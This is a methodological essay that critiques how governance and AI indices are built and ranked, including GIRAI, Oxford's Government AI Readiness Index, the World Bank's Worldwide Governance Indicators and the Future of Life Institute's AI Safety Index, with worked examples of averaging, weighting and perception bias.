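GIRAI averages scores at every level, starting within single indicators, where a country can lose points for doing more. If a country has two documents on a topic, its document score is the mean of their scores. A country with one perfect binding law has 16 points. If it adds a guideline, which can earn at most 9, and the researcher records both, its score drops to 12.5 or less. Civil society scores can fall in the same way. Four projects that each cover three of a dimension's four topics earn 0.75 out of 1, and a fifth that covers only one lowers the score to 0.65.

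Between pillars, the main issue is compensation, the property of an average by which a high score on one item makes up for a low score on another. Take two invented countries. Country A scores 80 on policy, 0 on civil society and 40 on enabling conditions, and country B scores 50, 60 and 70. With GIRAI's weights A is ahead:

A = 0.6 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 40 = 60

B = 0.6 × 50 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 = 57

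With equal weights, B leads 60 to 40. B would also take the lead with a much smaller change, moving just over three percentage points of weight from policy to civil society.

These are arithmetic averages, which allow full compensation. A geometric average multiplies the scores instead of adding them, after raising each to the power of its weight, so low scores cost more. A's geometric average is 0, because anything multiplied by 0 is 0. To soften this, GIRAI's auditors add 50 to each pillar score before averaging and subtract 50 afterwards:

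A = 130^0.6 × 50^0.1 × 90^0.3 − 50 ≈ 55.8

B = 100^0.6 × 110^0.1 × 120^0.3 − 50 ≈ 56.6

B now leads narrowly. If the auditors had added and subtracted 100 instead, A would be back in front.

| Method | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average, GIRAI's weights | 60 | 57 |
| Arithmetic average, equal weights | 40 | 60 |
| Geometric average, GIRAI's weights | 0 | 56.3 |
| The same, adding and subtracting 50 | 55.8 | 56.6 |
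| The same, adding and subtracting 100 | 57.4 | 56.7 |
| Arithmetic average, GIRAI's weights, with a 7% deduction for A | 55.8 | 57 |

The right average depends on whether strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. For the steps from a law to less harm, it mostly can't, which is an argument for a geometric average or something stricter. But geometric averages can also create odd trade-offs. The Human Development Index switched to one in 2010, and Ravallion showed that this greatly reduced the weight it implicitly puts on long life in poor countries. A poor country where life expectancy was falling could still improve its score with a little economic growth.

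Indicators can also be reported without averaging them. Schwab and colleagues look at four areas of rules for general-purpose AI: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Of their twenty jurisdictions, sixteen have provisions in at least three areas and eleven in all four, but only five have more than one provision in every area. In this kind of count, a jurisdiction can't make up for a missing area by having more provisions in another. The count doesn't produce a ranking, but it is closer to what a minister needs to know.

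GIRAI limits compensation through its deduction for governments' own unacceptable uses of AI, which multiplies the final score by 0.96 for one category of use, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more. With two categories, A would drop to 55.8 and fall behind B. Each further category lowers the score by less than the one before, and a fifth would not lower it at all. Because the deduction is a percentage, the maximum takes 8 points from a score of 80 but only 2 from a score of 20.

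Ranking the countries then hides how far apart their scores are. A's lead of 3 points under one method and B's lead of less than 1 point under another both appear as a difference of one place.

### Forty-seven rankings from the same data

GIRAI's auditors recalculated the ranking in 47 ways, using an adapted version of a tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Forty-two of these each combine one of seven normalisation methods, one of three sets of weights (GIRAI's, equal, or random within limits) and either an arithmetic or a geometric average. Four more use only a country's rank on each indicator. Two of these four are Borda counts, in which the first of 135 countries on an indicator gets 134 points, the second gets 133 and so on.

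The last recalculation uses the Copeland rule, which compares countries in pairs and gives each country the total weight of the pillars on which it scores higher. Under this rule A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4, and would still do so if A's policy score were only 51.

Adeleke and colleagues use some of these results to derive a rank interval for each country, which is the range of ranks it takes under other defensible methods.

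Norway's rank interval is [1,1] and South Sudan's is [135,135], so the top and bottom of the table are stable. The ranks in between depend more on the method. Under the linear models, which preserve the proportions of the original data, 65.2% of countries move ten places or fewer, and the rest move further.

| Country | Published rank | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | [1,1] |
| United States | 27 | [21,33] |
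| China | 42 | [40,72] |
| North Macedonia | 58 | [31,62] |
| South Africa | 77 | [48,79] |
| South Sudan | 135 | [135,135] |

Much of China's 35-place lead over South Africa depends on how GIRAI calculates its scores. Other methods can lower China by up to 30 places and raise South Africa by up to 29, but they can raise China or lower South Africa by only two. The weights are the most likely reason, since the audit found that they affect ranks more than the standard normalisation methods do, and equal weights would raise civil society's share from a tenth to a third.

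The published intervals exclude the geometric averages and the Copeland rule, the methods that depart furthest from GIRAI's own ranking. They use only the 15 of 47 rankings that combine a linear normalisation with an arithmetic average, and they drop each country's highest and lowest rank, which leaves 13. Adeleke and colleagues explain that this narrower set is easier to interpret and consistent with GIRAI's own choices of method. Geometric averages also react strongly to the many zeros in the survey data, which the authors regard as normal in a field this young.

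This is partly persuasive, because the Copeland rule and the Borda counts ignore the size of the gaps between countries, and a geometric average penalizes zeros that may only reflect unpublished documents. But whether a high score in one pillar should make up for a zero in another is one of the most debatable choices in the index, and the intervals are calculated as if GIRAI's choice were settled. A second interval covering all 47 rankings would show how much countries' ranks depend on that choice.

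The intervals also don't account for errors in the evidence, because every recalculation uses the same answers. Norway's interval of [1,1] shows that the methods agree on its rank, but if a researcher had misread a Norwegian law, all 13 rankings would contain the same mistake.

### When the index itself changes

Comparing ranks over time is harder still, because makers revise their methods. The 2024 edition of Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index covered 188 countries with 40 indicators in three pillars, according to the Tashkent Times. The 2025 edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025), covers 195 countries with 69 indicators in six pillars. Earlier editions assessed how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while the new one assesses how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", which includes promoting AI in the wider economy and managing its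 harms.

Between these two editions China rose from 23rd to 8th. The change of method could have produced much of the rise by itself. The rise may also reflect growing evidence of China's strength in research, AI models and chips, which is how Iida and colleagues explain it. They think a complete picture would put China higher still. Within the new edition, China's rank also depends on how the pillar scores are combined. A simple average of the six published scores would put China 12th instead of 8th, and Denmark 5th instead of 11th, so Oxford must be combining them in some other way. To separate China's progress from the change in the index, Oxford would have to score the same year's data with both methods.

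GIRAI also changed its method between editions, but it compares them more cautiously. It matched 14 of the new indicators to their counterparts in the first edition and reclassified old evidence where the definitions had changed. It then compares only simple facts, such as whether a document exists and whether it is binding. This doesn't show which countries have risen or fallen overall, but the changes it does show are more likely to be real.

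Oxford's 2025 ranks then changed without a new edition. In January 2026 a new version replaced the December report, and a footnote in it admits that the earlier one contained "incorrect scores and rankings". The footnote doesn't explain what went wrong. News reports from December preserve some of the old figures. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, gives ranks for 17 Asian countries, and 13 of them differ from January's. These are the largest changes, along with China's:

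| Country | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 8 | 5 |
| China | 6 | 8 |
| Taiwan | 26 | 31 |
| Indonesia | 42 | 46 |
| Philippines | 49 | 43 |
| Vietnam | 57 | 45 |
| Mongolia | 100 | 94 |
| Laos | 130 | 125 |
| North Korea | 171 | 167 |

The top of the table also changed. Nasha Niva's *Worst in Europe. Belarus among outsiders in the global AI ranking* lists December's top six as the United States, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and China. In January France was ahead of the United Kingdom, and South Korea was ahead of Germany.

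The Philippines' pillar scores suggest what Oxford may have corrected. Two of the six, policy capacity and public sector adoption, are identical in both versions. Three rose by about 1.5 points. Governance rose by exactly 12.5, from 70.84 to 83.34. A rise that round could come from changing one or two items with fixed scores, such as whether the country has a particular document, but this is a guess.

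Vietnam's correction of 12 places is nearly as large as the 14-place rise in a year that the Ukrainian government announced in December (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, *+14 spots in a year*, 2025). The corrected version changed the Philippines' rise from seven places to 13. Oxford had also reissued the *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) two weeks after publication, with what it called minor corrections. Oxford deserves credit for publishing corrections, but anyone who quotes one of its ranks needs to give the version as well as the year.

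### Indices built from other indices

Errors can also spread from one index to another, because index makers borrow each other's scores. Several of GIRAI's borrowed indicators are themselves composite indices, such as the Global Peace Index and the Global Cybersecurity Index. Each has its own normalisation, imputation and weights, none of which appear in GIRAI's formulas.

An index that borrows another index as an indicator can count the same thing twice. Suppose an index gives internet access a weight of 5% and gives 10% to a connectivity index in which internet access makes up 40%. Internet access then counts for 9% of the score (5% + 10% × 40%), although its published weight is 5%.

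GIRAI has overlaps of this kind. Its figures on labour rights and access to public information come from the World Justice Project, and its figures on democracy and civil society come from the Varieties of Democracy project. Its rule-of-law score comes from the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which draw on both projects. Oxford's 2024 edition used the Mobile Connectivity Index, from the phone industry association GSMA, in two parts of the same pillar, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*. GIRAI also uses that index twice, for the affordability of phones and for the gender gap in mobile internet use. If Oxford and GIRAI rate a country similarly, some of the similarity may come from the GSMA data they share.

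Overlap between indicators can be useful, because averaging several independent measures of the rule of law should give a more accurate result than any one of them. But it is hard to know whether the measures are independent. GIRAI's auditors found no pairs of indicators with a correlation above 0.92, which rules out near-duplicates but not partial overlap.

Borrowed scores also go out of date. GIRAI's 2026 edition uses the 2024 versions of the cybersecurity and mobile connectivity indices, so part of a country's score describes conditions at least two years earlier. If one of those sources issued a correction like Oxford's, the error would stay in GIRAI's scores until its makers downloaded the data again.

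## What expert and business perceptions add, and how they mislead

GIRAI takes its rule-of-law score from the Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI), a World Bank dataset that AGILE also uses. The WGI cover more than 200 economies and consist entirely of perception data. The Bank combines the opinions of experts, business managers and households about each government into six scores. These cover the rule of law, corruption, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, and how far citizens can choose their rulers and hold them to account. Researchers have argued about the scores for two decades, so their faults are better known than those of any AI index.

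*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a revised method that the World Bank introduced in December 2025 and applied to every year back to 1996. The method uses more than 400 survey questions and expert ratings from 35 sources. Fourteen sources are surveys of households or firms, such as the Gallup World Poll. The other 21 are assessments by experts at development banks, campaign groups, universities and companies that sell risk ratings. Surveys account for just under a quarter of the 264,000 observations, and experts supply the rest.

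Jiang and colleagues give four reasons for relying on opinions, including the following three. First, people act on what they expect from a government, so someone who thinks the police won't come may not report a crime, whatever the law says. Second, corruption and some other problems leave no written record. Third, opinions can reveal that a government isn't applying its own rules. Under GIRAI's formula, a flawless law that nobody has applied scores 73 out of 100 on a topic. A survey of the firms subject to that law might reveal that no inspector had ever visited them.

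The fourth reason is that opinions are harder to game, because passing a law is easier than changing what thousands of respondents think. The Bank now makes this claim more cautiously. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024) wrote in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* that perceptions were "not susceptible" to gaming, while Jiang and colleagues say only that perceptions can reduce the opportunities for it.

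Households and firms that answer surveys have direct experience of officials, but may be afraid to criticise them. Experts who rate countries speak more freely and use the same definitions in every country, but there are fewer of them and they may repeat one another's judgements.

### How the model combines opinions

The Bank treats each source as a noisy signal of a quality that nobody can observe directly. Its "unobserved components model" is

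y = α + β(g + ε)

Here y is the score a source gives a country, g is the true quality of, for example, the country's rule of law, and ε is the source's error. The constants α and β allow for how each source uses its scale. The units of g are standard deviations, and most countries fall between −2.5 and 2.5.

If a source has an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.2, and scores a country at 0.74, the source's signal for that country is (0.74 − 0.5) ÷ 0.2 = 1.2, which puts the country well above average.

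The model then averages the signals, giving more weight to sources with smaller errors. If σ² is the variance of a source's error, its precision is 1/σ² and its weight is

w = precision ÷ (1 + the sum of all the precisions)

Take three sources with error variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their precisions are 2, 2 and 1, so the denominator is 6.

| Source | Error variance | Precision | Weight | Signal | Weight × signal |
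|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 1/3 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The country's estimated quality is 0.75. The weights add up to 5/6, and the remaining sixth goes to the global average, which is 0 here. The estimate for a country with few or imprecise sources is therefore closer to the average.

The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the same denominator, or 1/√6 ≈ 0.41. The Bank multiplies this by 1.64 to get a 90% margin of error, which here is about 0.67 either way. The country's true quality therefore probably lies between 0.08 and 1.42. The margin depends on which sources cover a country, and it would be the same if A, B and C had agreed exactly. A typical country has about nine sources per score, according to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

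The Bank advises users not to treat a difference between two countries as meaningful if their margins of error overlap. By this rule, about 60% of country pairs were distinguishable in 2024.

Changes over time are much harder to detect. Kaufmann and Kraay found that only 0.2% of one-year changes were statistically significant under the previous method. Under the new one, about 7% of countries improved significantly on a typical score between 2004 and 2024, and about 6% declined. The WGI can therefore rarely show whether last year's reform worked. The World Bank's *What are the WGI?* describes the scores as "often too coarse" to guide specific reforms.

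The 2025 revision did make comparisons over time easier to interpret. The old model fixed the global average at zero every year, so no score would have changed if every government had improved equally. The new one lets the average move. It also adds a 0–100 scale, where 100 represents an imaginary country with the best possible rating from every source with global coverage. Another country's progress therefore can't lower a score as it can on the indicators GIRAI borrows.

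### When sources share an error

Nobody can measure a source's error directly, because nobody can observe g. The model estimates it from how well the sources agree. If their errors are independent, the correlation between sources 1 and 2 is

r = 1 ÷ √((1 + σ₁²)(1 + σ₂²))

In the example, A and B correlate at 0.67 with each other, and each correlates at 0.58 with C. These correlations are enough to calculate all three error variances. The Bank's calculation for its 35 sources is more complex, but it also gives more weight to sources that agree closely with the others.

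This is sensible only if the sources make independent mistakes. Suppose ten sources each have an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the variance of their average error is 1/10, or 0.1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is

1/10 + 9/10 × 0.5 = 0.55

These ten sources together are about as informative as two independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the variance can never fall below 0.5.

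The model also can't distinguish a shared error from real quality, so the score would appear more precise the more the sources copied one another. The ten sources in this example would have a correlation of 0.75 with one another. Assuming independent errors, the model would estimate each source's error variance at 0.33 when the true figure is 1, and it would report a standard error of 0.18 when the correct figure is about 0.60.

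Kaufmann and Kraay acknowledge that the model gives more weight to sources with shared errors, when it should give them less. They say this is hard to correct because the data show how far two sources agree, but not how much of the agreement comes from a common mistake. As a precaution, the Bank excludes expert ratings that explicitly draw on other ratings.

This is also why the WGI leave out the best-known perception measure, Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. That index combines existing expert and business ratings of public-sector corruption, many from organisations that also supply the WGI, so including it would count those ratings twice. The overlap also makes agreement between the index and the WGI's corruption score weak evidence that either is right. GIRAI has no rule against such overlaps.

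Analysts can still look at a rival's ratings or read the same newspapers even if open copying is excluded. Kaufmann and Kraay tested for this indirectly by calculating the correlations among ratings from four companies that sell them and two surveys of business executives for every year since 2005. If the companies copied one another, they should agree more with each other than with the executives, and their agreement should grow over time. For five of the six WGI scores, the companies agreed with one another no more than they agreed with the executives. Their agreement did not grow over time on any of the six.

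Kaufmann and Kraay call this evidence "suggestive, not conclusive", which is fair. The test assumes that executives and analysts make different mistakes, but Kaufmann and Kraay chose these six sources because they all reflect a business point of view on governance. If executives and analysts get their impressions of a distant country from the same business press, the test would miss the errors they share.

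In an earlier reply to critics, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project*, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2007) argue that sources using similar reports may agree because the reports are accurate. They may be right, but we can't tell from the correlations between the sources.

In the Bank's newer checks, Jiang and colleagues dropped each source in turn, and the resulting scores had correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 with the originals. Weighting all the sources equally gave correlations of at least 0.97. So no single source or set of weights determines the scores, but neither check would detect a mistake that most of the sources share.

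Some of the reported precision also comes from old data. When a source publishes nothing in a year, the Bank reuses its last figures. Without the reused figures, standard errors for 2024 would be 3% to 8% larger. Opinions change slowly, so the practice is reasonable, but a survey from 2022 can't reflect what happened in 2024.

### Growth, business interests and unclear concepts

A halo effect occurs when a good impression of one thing improves judgements of another. The political scientist Marcus Kurtz and the sociologist Andrew Schrank argued that economic growth has this effect on governance ratings, because people assume that a country with a booming economy has a competent government. They found that countries with faster growth in the previous two years had higher scores for government effectiveness, after allowing for income, education and population.

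Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2006), in *Growth and Governance*, repeated the analysis for all six scores in each of seven years. Recent growth was associated with significantly better scores in 32 of the 42 cases. They then used the logarithm of income, as economists usually do, and replaced the education measure with one available for about 150 countries instead of 100. With these changes, the association was significantly positive in only six cases and significantly negative in seven.

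They also argued that good government could itself cause growth. When they added growth over the previous 20 years to the original analysis of government effectiveness, recent growth was significant in only one of five years. Even if Kurtz and Schrank's estimate was right, the halo effect explained only 1.6% to 5.6% of the variation between countries.

This largely answers the claim about short-term growth, but experts could still be rating countries higher for their wealth or reputation. All of these calculations hold income constant, so if experts assume that rich countries are well governed, the income variable accounts for that bias and the growth results can't be used to detect it. This matters for AI indices because their scores already rise with national income.

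More recent evidence suggests that growth does affect what ordinary people think of their government. Marginal Revolution's *Growth Experiences and Trust in Government* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study of 3.3 million survey respondents in 166 countries. The study compares age groups and finds that people who have lived through more growth trust their government more and rate its performance higher. Recent growth seems to matter most. People of different ages in the same country live under the same government, so differences in its quality can't easily explain the result. The effect may be weaker in the WGI, which rely mainly on experts.

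Kurtz and Schrank's second objection is that the WGI favour the views of business, which tends to like low taxes and light regulation. Kaufmann and colleagues replied that if executives had a distinctive view of government, surveys of firms would correlate more strongly with one another than with other sources. They compared one large survey of executives with the other sources on government effectiveness for 2005. It correlated at 0.74 and 0.43 with two other surveys of firms, and at 0.7 with a survey of African households across 23 countries.

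So executives and citizens broadly agree on which governments are competent, but they could still disagree about a particular kind of rule. The Bank defines regulatory quality as a government's ability to make and implement policies and regulations "that promote private sector development". An AI regulator that did its job well by delaying the release of a dangerous model might still lower that score if executives saw the delay as a burden.

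In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, Kurtz and Schrank point out a related gap in the rule-of-law score, which concentrates on courts, police and contracts and largely ignores the inspectors who enforce rules on labour, food, medicines and the environment. Those inspectors do the work that most resembles AI oversight. The Bank's current definition still names contracts, property rights, the police, courts and crime.

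Kurtz and Schrank also object that the WGI's concept of the rule of law keeps changing. It was first defined as respect for the rules that govern people's interactions, and later as the quality of contract enforcement, police and courts. Italy's score fell from 0.97 in 1996 to 0.37 in 2006, too close to Tunisia's 0.38 to distinguish the two countries, since Italy's standard error was 0.14. Kurtz and Schrank suspect that some of Italy's fall came from the change of definition, because much of Italian life depends on informal relationships that the later wording leaves out. They don't test this.

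*What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?* (Thomas, 2009) goes further, arguing that the WGI's developers have never shown that the scores have construct validity. If the scores measure something other than governance, the problem is "wrong data, rather than poor data", and better statistics can't fix it.

Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2009), in *Response to "What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?"*, reject the test itself. They argue that governance has no agreed definition, so anyone may propose one, and critics who prefer another can build a rival index. They also object to judging a measure by whether it correlates with what theory predicts. If a theory held that countries early in the alphabet were less corrupt, the WGI's corruption score would fail the test, because its correlation with alphabetical order is −0.06, while the alphabetical order of the World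 Bank's three-letter country codes would pass with a correlation of 0.85.

The example shows why, as Gisselquist argued, researchers shouldn't choose a measure because it fits their theory. Researchers can also examine construct validity by comparing opinions about corruption with money that has actually gone missing. This comparison requires no theory about what corruption causes, so the reply doesn't apply to it.

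Langbein and Knack (2010), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, concluded that the six scores appear to measure one broad concept rather than six separate ones. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010), in *Response to: “The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None”*, answered that a high correlation can't show why two things go together. Education and earnings, for example, are strongly correlated but are different things. Similarly, accountable governments may have less corruption because voters can remove corrupt politicians.

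That is a good answer about causes, but if all the scores rise and fall together, they are little help to someone who wants to know whether a country's courts are weaker than its civil service. The 2025 revision may have made this worse by counting some questions towards two scores. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this automatically raises the correlations.

The same overlap is one reason the Bank doesn't publish an overall score. Because many sources feed several of the six scores, the scores' errors are probably related, and the Bank couldn't calculate a reliable margin of error for a combined figure. It also thinks a single number for governance would be too broad to interpret. GIRAI and AGILE both publish an overall score. AGILE's includes patents and school mathematics results, and both indices combine things at least as varied as the Bank's six scores.

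### Checking opinions against facts

In *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (2009), the economist Benjamin Olken compared villagers' opinions about corruption with a physical measure of it, using road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors collected local prices. Olken treated the difference between the estimated cost and each village's official spending as missing money. Separately, villagers said how likely they thought corruption in the project was.

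Villagers' opinions contained only a little information about corruption. A 10% rise in missing expenditure went with a rise of only about 0.8% in the probability that a villager suspected corruption. Villagers could detect inflated prices but not inflated quantities of material, which accounted for most of the missing money. People in ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption than people in other villages, although less money was missing in the mixed ones. So the opinions were biased as well as noisy, and averaging more of them wouldn't have removed the bias.

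Mireille Razafindrakoto and François Roubaud's *Are International Databases on Corruption Reliable?* (2010) compares survey answers from tens of thousands of people in the main cities of eight African countries with predictions of those answers by experts on the countries. The surveys asked whether respondents had personally been victims of corruption in the past year. About 13% said yes, while the experts expected roughly half to do so. The experts were also poor at identifying which countries had more bribery, although their opinions matched the international corruption indices.

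The experts were predicting answers to the same question that households were asked, so the common defence that experts have grand corruption in mind while households report small bribes doesn't apply here. Respondents may have concealed some bribes, but for the experts to be right, they would have had to conceal about three quarters of them. The match with the international indices is especially worrying because it suggests that experts in different organisations may share a mistaken picture of a country.

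Ratings by the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which surveys thousands of country experts, indicate that democracy has declined around the world over the past decade. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at events that depend less on judgement, such as whether governments lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. They found little sign of a global decline and suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of all the news coverage of democratic decline.

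V-Dem researchers replied that these events are too crude a measure. A leader who takes control of the courts and television can keep holding and winning elections, or even occasionally lose one, while democracy weakens. They also pointed out that deciding which facts to count requires judgement, and said their own checks gave little sign that the experts had become harsher. Neither side can directly observe the true level of democracy, so the dispute is hard to resolve. The dispute matters for AI indices because GIRAI takes its democracy score from V-Dem.

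Olken's study is more conclusive because the missing sand and gravel can be estimated without relying on anyone's opinion. For AI oversight, the nearest equivalent would be a full record of what developers' tests found and what regulators did about it.

### Can experts see AI oversight?

The perception data in AI indices mostly describe things other than AI. GIRAI's perception data describe a country's institutions in general, and a country with excellent courts may have nobody who can inspect an AI model. GIRAI's rank intervals also don't account for the WGI's margins of error.

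An index maker could instead ask experts how well a country oversees AI, much as some scorecards use expert panels to grade companies. But much of the relevant evidence is confidential, and few people outside an AI company and its regulator know whether an inspection found anything or whether a warning delayed a release. By contrast, a survey of firms about corruption can draw on experience, because firms know whether an official has asked them for a bribe.

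For example, California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of its incidents. If this is true, experts who relied on public information would all have underestimated the number, however carefully they worked. Ten of them might have agreed closely, and in a model like the Bank's, their agreement would have made the estimate look precise.

Expert opinion can also change at the wrong time. A panel would probably have lowered OpenAI's rating when the company announced the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, although the weakness in its controls existed before then. Because OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, the lower rating would partly have penalized it for being open, while a company that kept a similar incident secret would have kept its score.

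A survey of insiders would be more informative. It could ask staff at AI companies, regulators and outside testers about things they have experienced, such as whether a regulator's question led to another test in the past year. That would be closer to asking households about bribes than to asking experts for their impressions. But insiders' answers may reflect their own interests. Kurtz and Schrank observe that when a government evicts squatters, the squatters will see the eviction as a threat to property, while landlords will see it as a defence of property. Developers and regulators could disagree in the same way about an order to shut down a model. Insiders might also be afraid to answer candidly, because there are so few leading AI companies that an employer might recognise an anonymous answer.

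California's reporting law will make a small version of Olken's comparison possible. The state's annual summaries of incident reports begin in 2027. Before each one, researchers could ask experts to estimate the number of reports, then compare the estimates with the official figure. This would test only what experts know about incidents that meet the law's high threshold, so it would miss cases like the July intrusion.

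## How AI companies are graded on safety

The best-known grades for AI companies also rest on expert opinion. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded nine leading developers on a file of evidence, much of which came from the companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. In the Summer 2026 edition, the highest overall grade was a C+, and three companies failed.

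### From evidence to a grade

The institute's staff first choose the indicators, 37 in this edition, and sort them into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark results, watermarking, incidents, military use | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company's published policy identifies and treats catastrophic risks | B- |
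| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing | B |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about how models should behave, pledges, incident reporting | B+ |

Staff then collect evidence, in this case up to 3 June 2026. They use companies' technical reports, research papers, news stories and benchmark results. They also send each company a 35-question survey about things it may not have published, such as its whistleblowing policy. All of this goes into grading sheets, arranged by company and indicator.

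Seven reviewers work from these sheets. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, whose team produces the AGILE Index. Each reviewer gives a company one grade per domain and decides how much each indicator counts toward it. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers (A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7 and so on, down to 0.7 for D- and 0 for F). It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

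Letting reviewers choose the weights has an advantage over a fixed formula like GIRAI's, because a reviewer who thinks watermarking matters much less than a wrongful death can grade accordingly. But nobody outside the panel can repeat the calculation, so the index does badly on one of Gisselquist's critical questions. The domains themselves have fixed weights of one sixth each, and a high grade in one can offset a low grade in another. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information, for example, partly offsets its D+ for existential safety.

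The reviewers also get a written scale for each domain. For Risk Assessment, an F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." If a company has published no tests but has caused no known serious harm, the reviewer has to decide which half of that description matters more.

### What the scores can and cannot separate

The table compares the new scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), the Winter 2025 edition.

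| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | 2026 grade | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | No |

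The evidence stops seven weeks before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion, so none of these grades reflect it.

The top three companies' scores barely changed. OpenAI lost 0.03 points, which put it below the 2.3 minimum for a C+ and lowered its grade to a C, though one passage of the report still gives it a C+. Meta gained 0.22 points and rose from sixth place to fourth. A smaller gain would have been enough to overtake xAI and Z.ai, because both of their scores fell.

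Comparing these two editions is more reliable than comparing Oxford's, because the institute kept 35 of the indicators and most of the panel. It added two indicators to Current Harms, on safety incidents and on military use. Some of the changes in scores are still hard to believe. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), then 1.02, then 0.47. It got an F for Safety Frameworks all three times. Its practices may have improved and then worsened within a year, but the reviewers may also have changed how they interpreted very little evidence. In the governance domain, they disagreed about how to interpret the limited evidence on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

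Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba is too small to mean anything. Suppose that five reviewers graded each domain. If one of them moved a company up one step in one domain, say from C to C+, its overall score would rise by

0.3 ÷ 5 ÷ 6 = 0.01

A move from F to D- is worth 0.7 instead of 0.3, so it would add about 0.023. One reviewer's choice between an F and a D- could therefore reverse the order of the two companies. Alibaba's letter grades are the same as Z.ai's in five domains and better in the sixth, governance, where Alibaba has a D- and Z.ai an F. Z.ai scores higher only because of decimals that are lost when scores are converted to letters.

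The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed about either company. Confidentiality may help reviewers grade frankly, but the institute could publish the range of grades for each company without naming anyone. The World Bank, by contrast, publishes a margin of error with every governance score. The gap between Google DeepMind's 2.01 and Meta's 1.32 would probably remain if the reviewers changed, since it equals more than two full steps in every domain.

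### Poor safety or poor disclosure?

The institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, so it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety. It also can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether companies follow their safety frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardised external audit exists.

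Every company that answered the institute's survey ranks above every company that didn't. xAI stopped answering this year, and its score fell by nearly half. Answering can help a company's grade because it is one of the 37 indicators and because it gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, for instance on internal whistleblowing rules. But the rankings don't prove that answering raised anyone's grade, since companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer, and xAI had other problems.

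Four more indicators record whether a company has reported to the G7's voluntary scheme, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signed the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, or endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute organised that statement itself. These four indicators and the survey make up half of the Information Sharing domain, and with equal weights they would account for a twelfth of the overall score.

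Signing a safety commitment is weak evidence of what a company does. Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments, which include publishing a safety framework, but neither has published one. The reviewers seem to have taken this into account, since one of them dismissed such commitments as generic, and Mistral got an F for Safety Frameworks despite signing, while Alibaba got a D- without signing.

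Disclosure can also lower a grade. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing relates to its internal use of a model. It said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute now lists this among its criticisms of OpenAI. Similarly, the Netherlands lost four places in GIRAI because of its openness.

A company can earn a better grade for a longer safety framework that commits it to less. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, and reviewers praised the framework's detailed definitions and thresholds and its provision for outside review. But in the same period Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with one that depends on what competitors do. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers may have weighed both changes and judged the new framework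 better overall, but the grade doesn't show whether they did.

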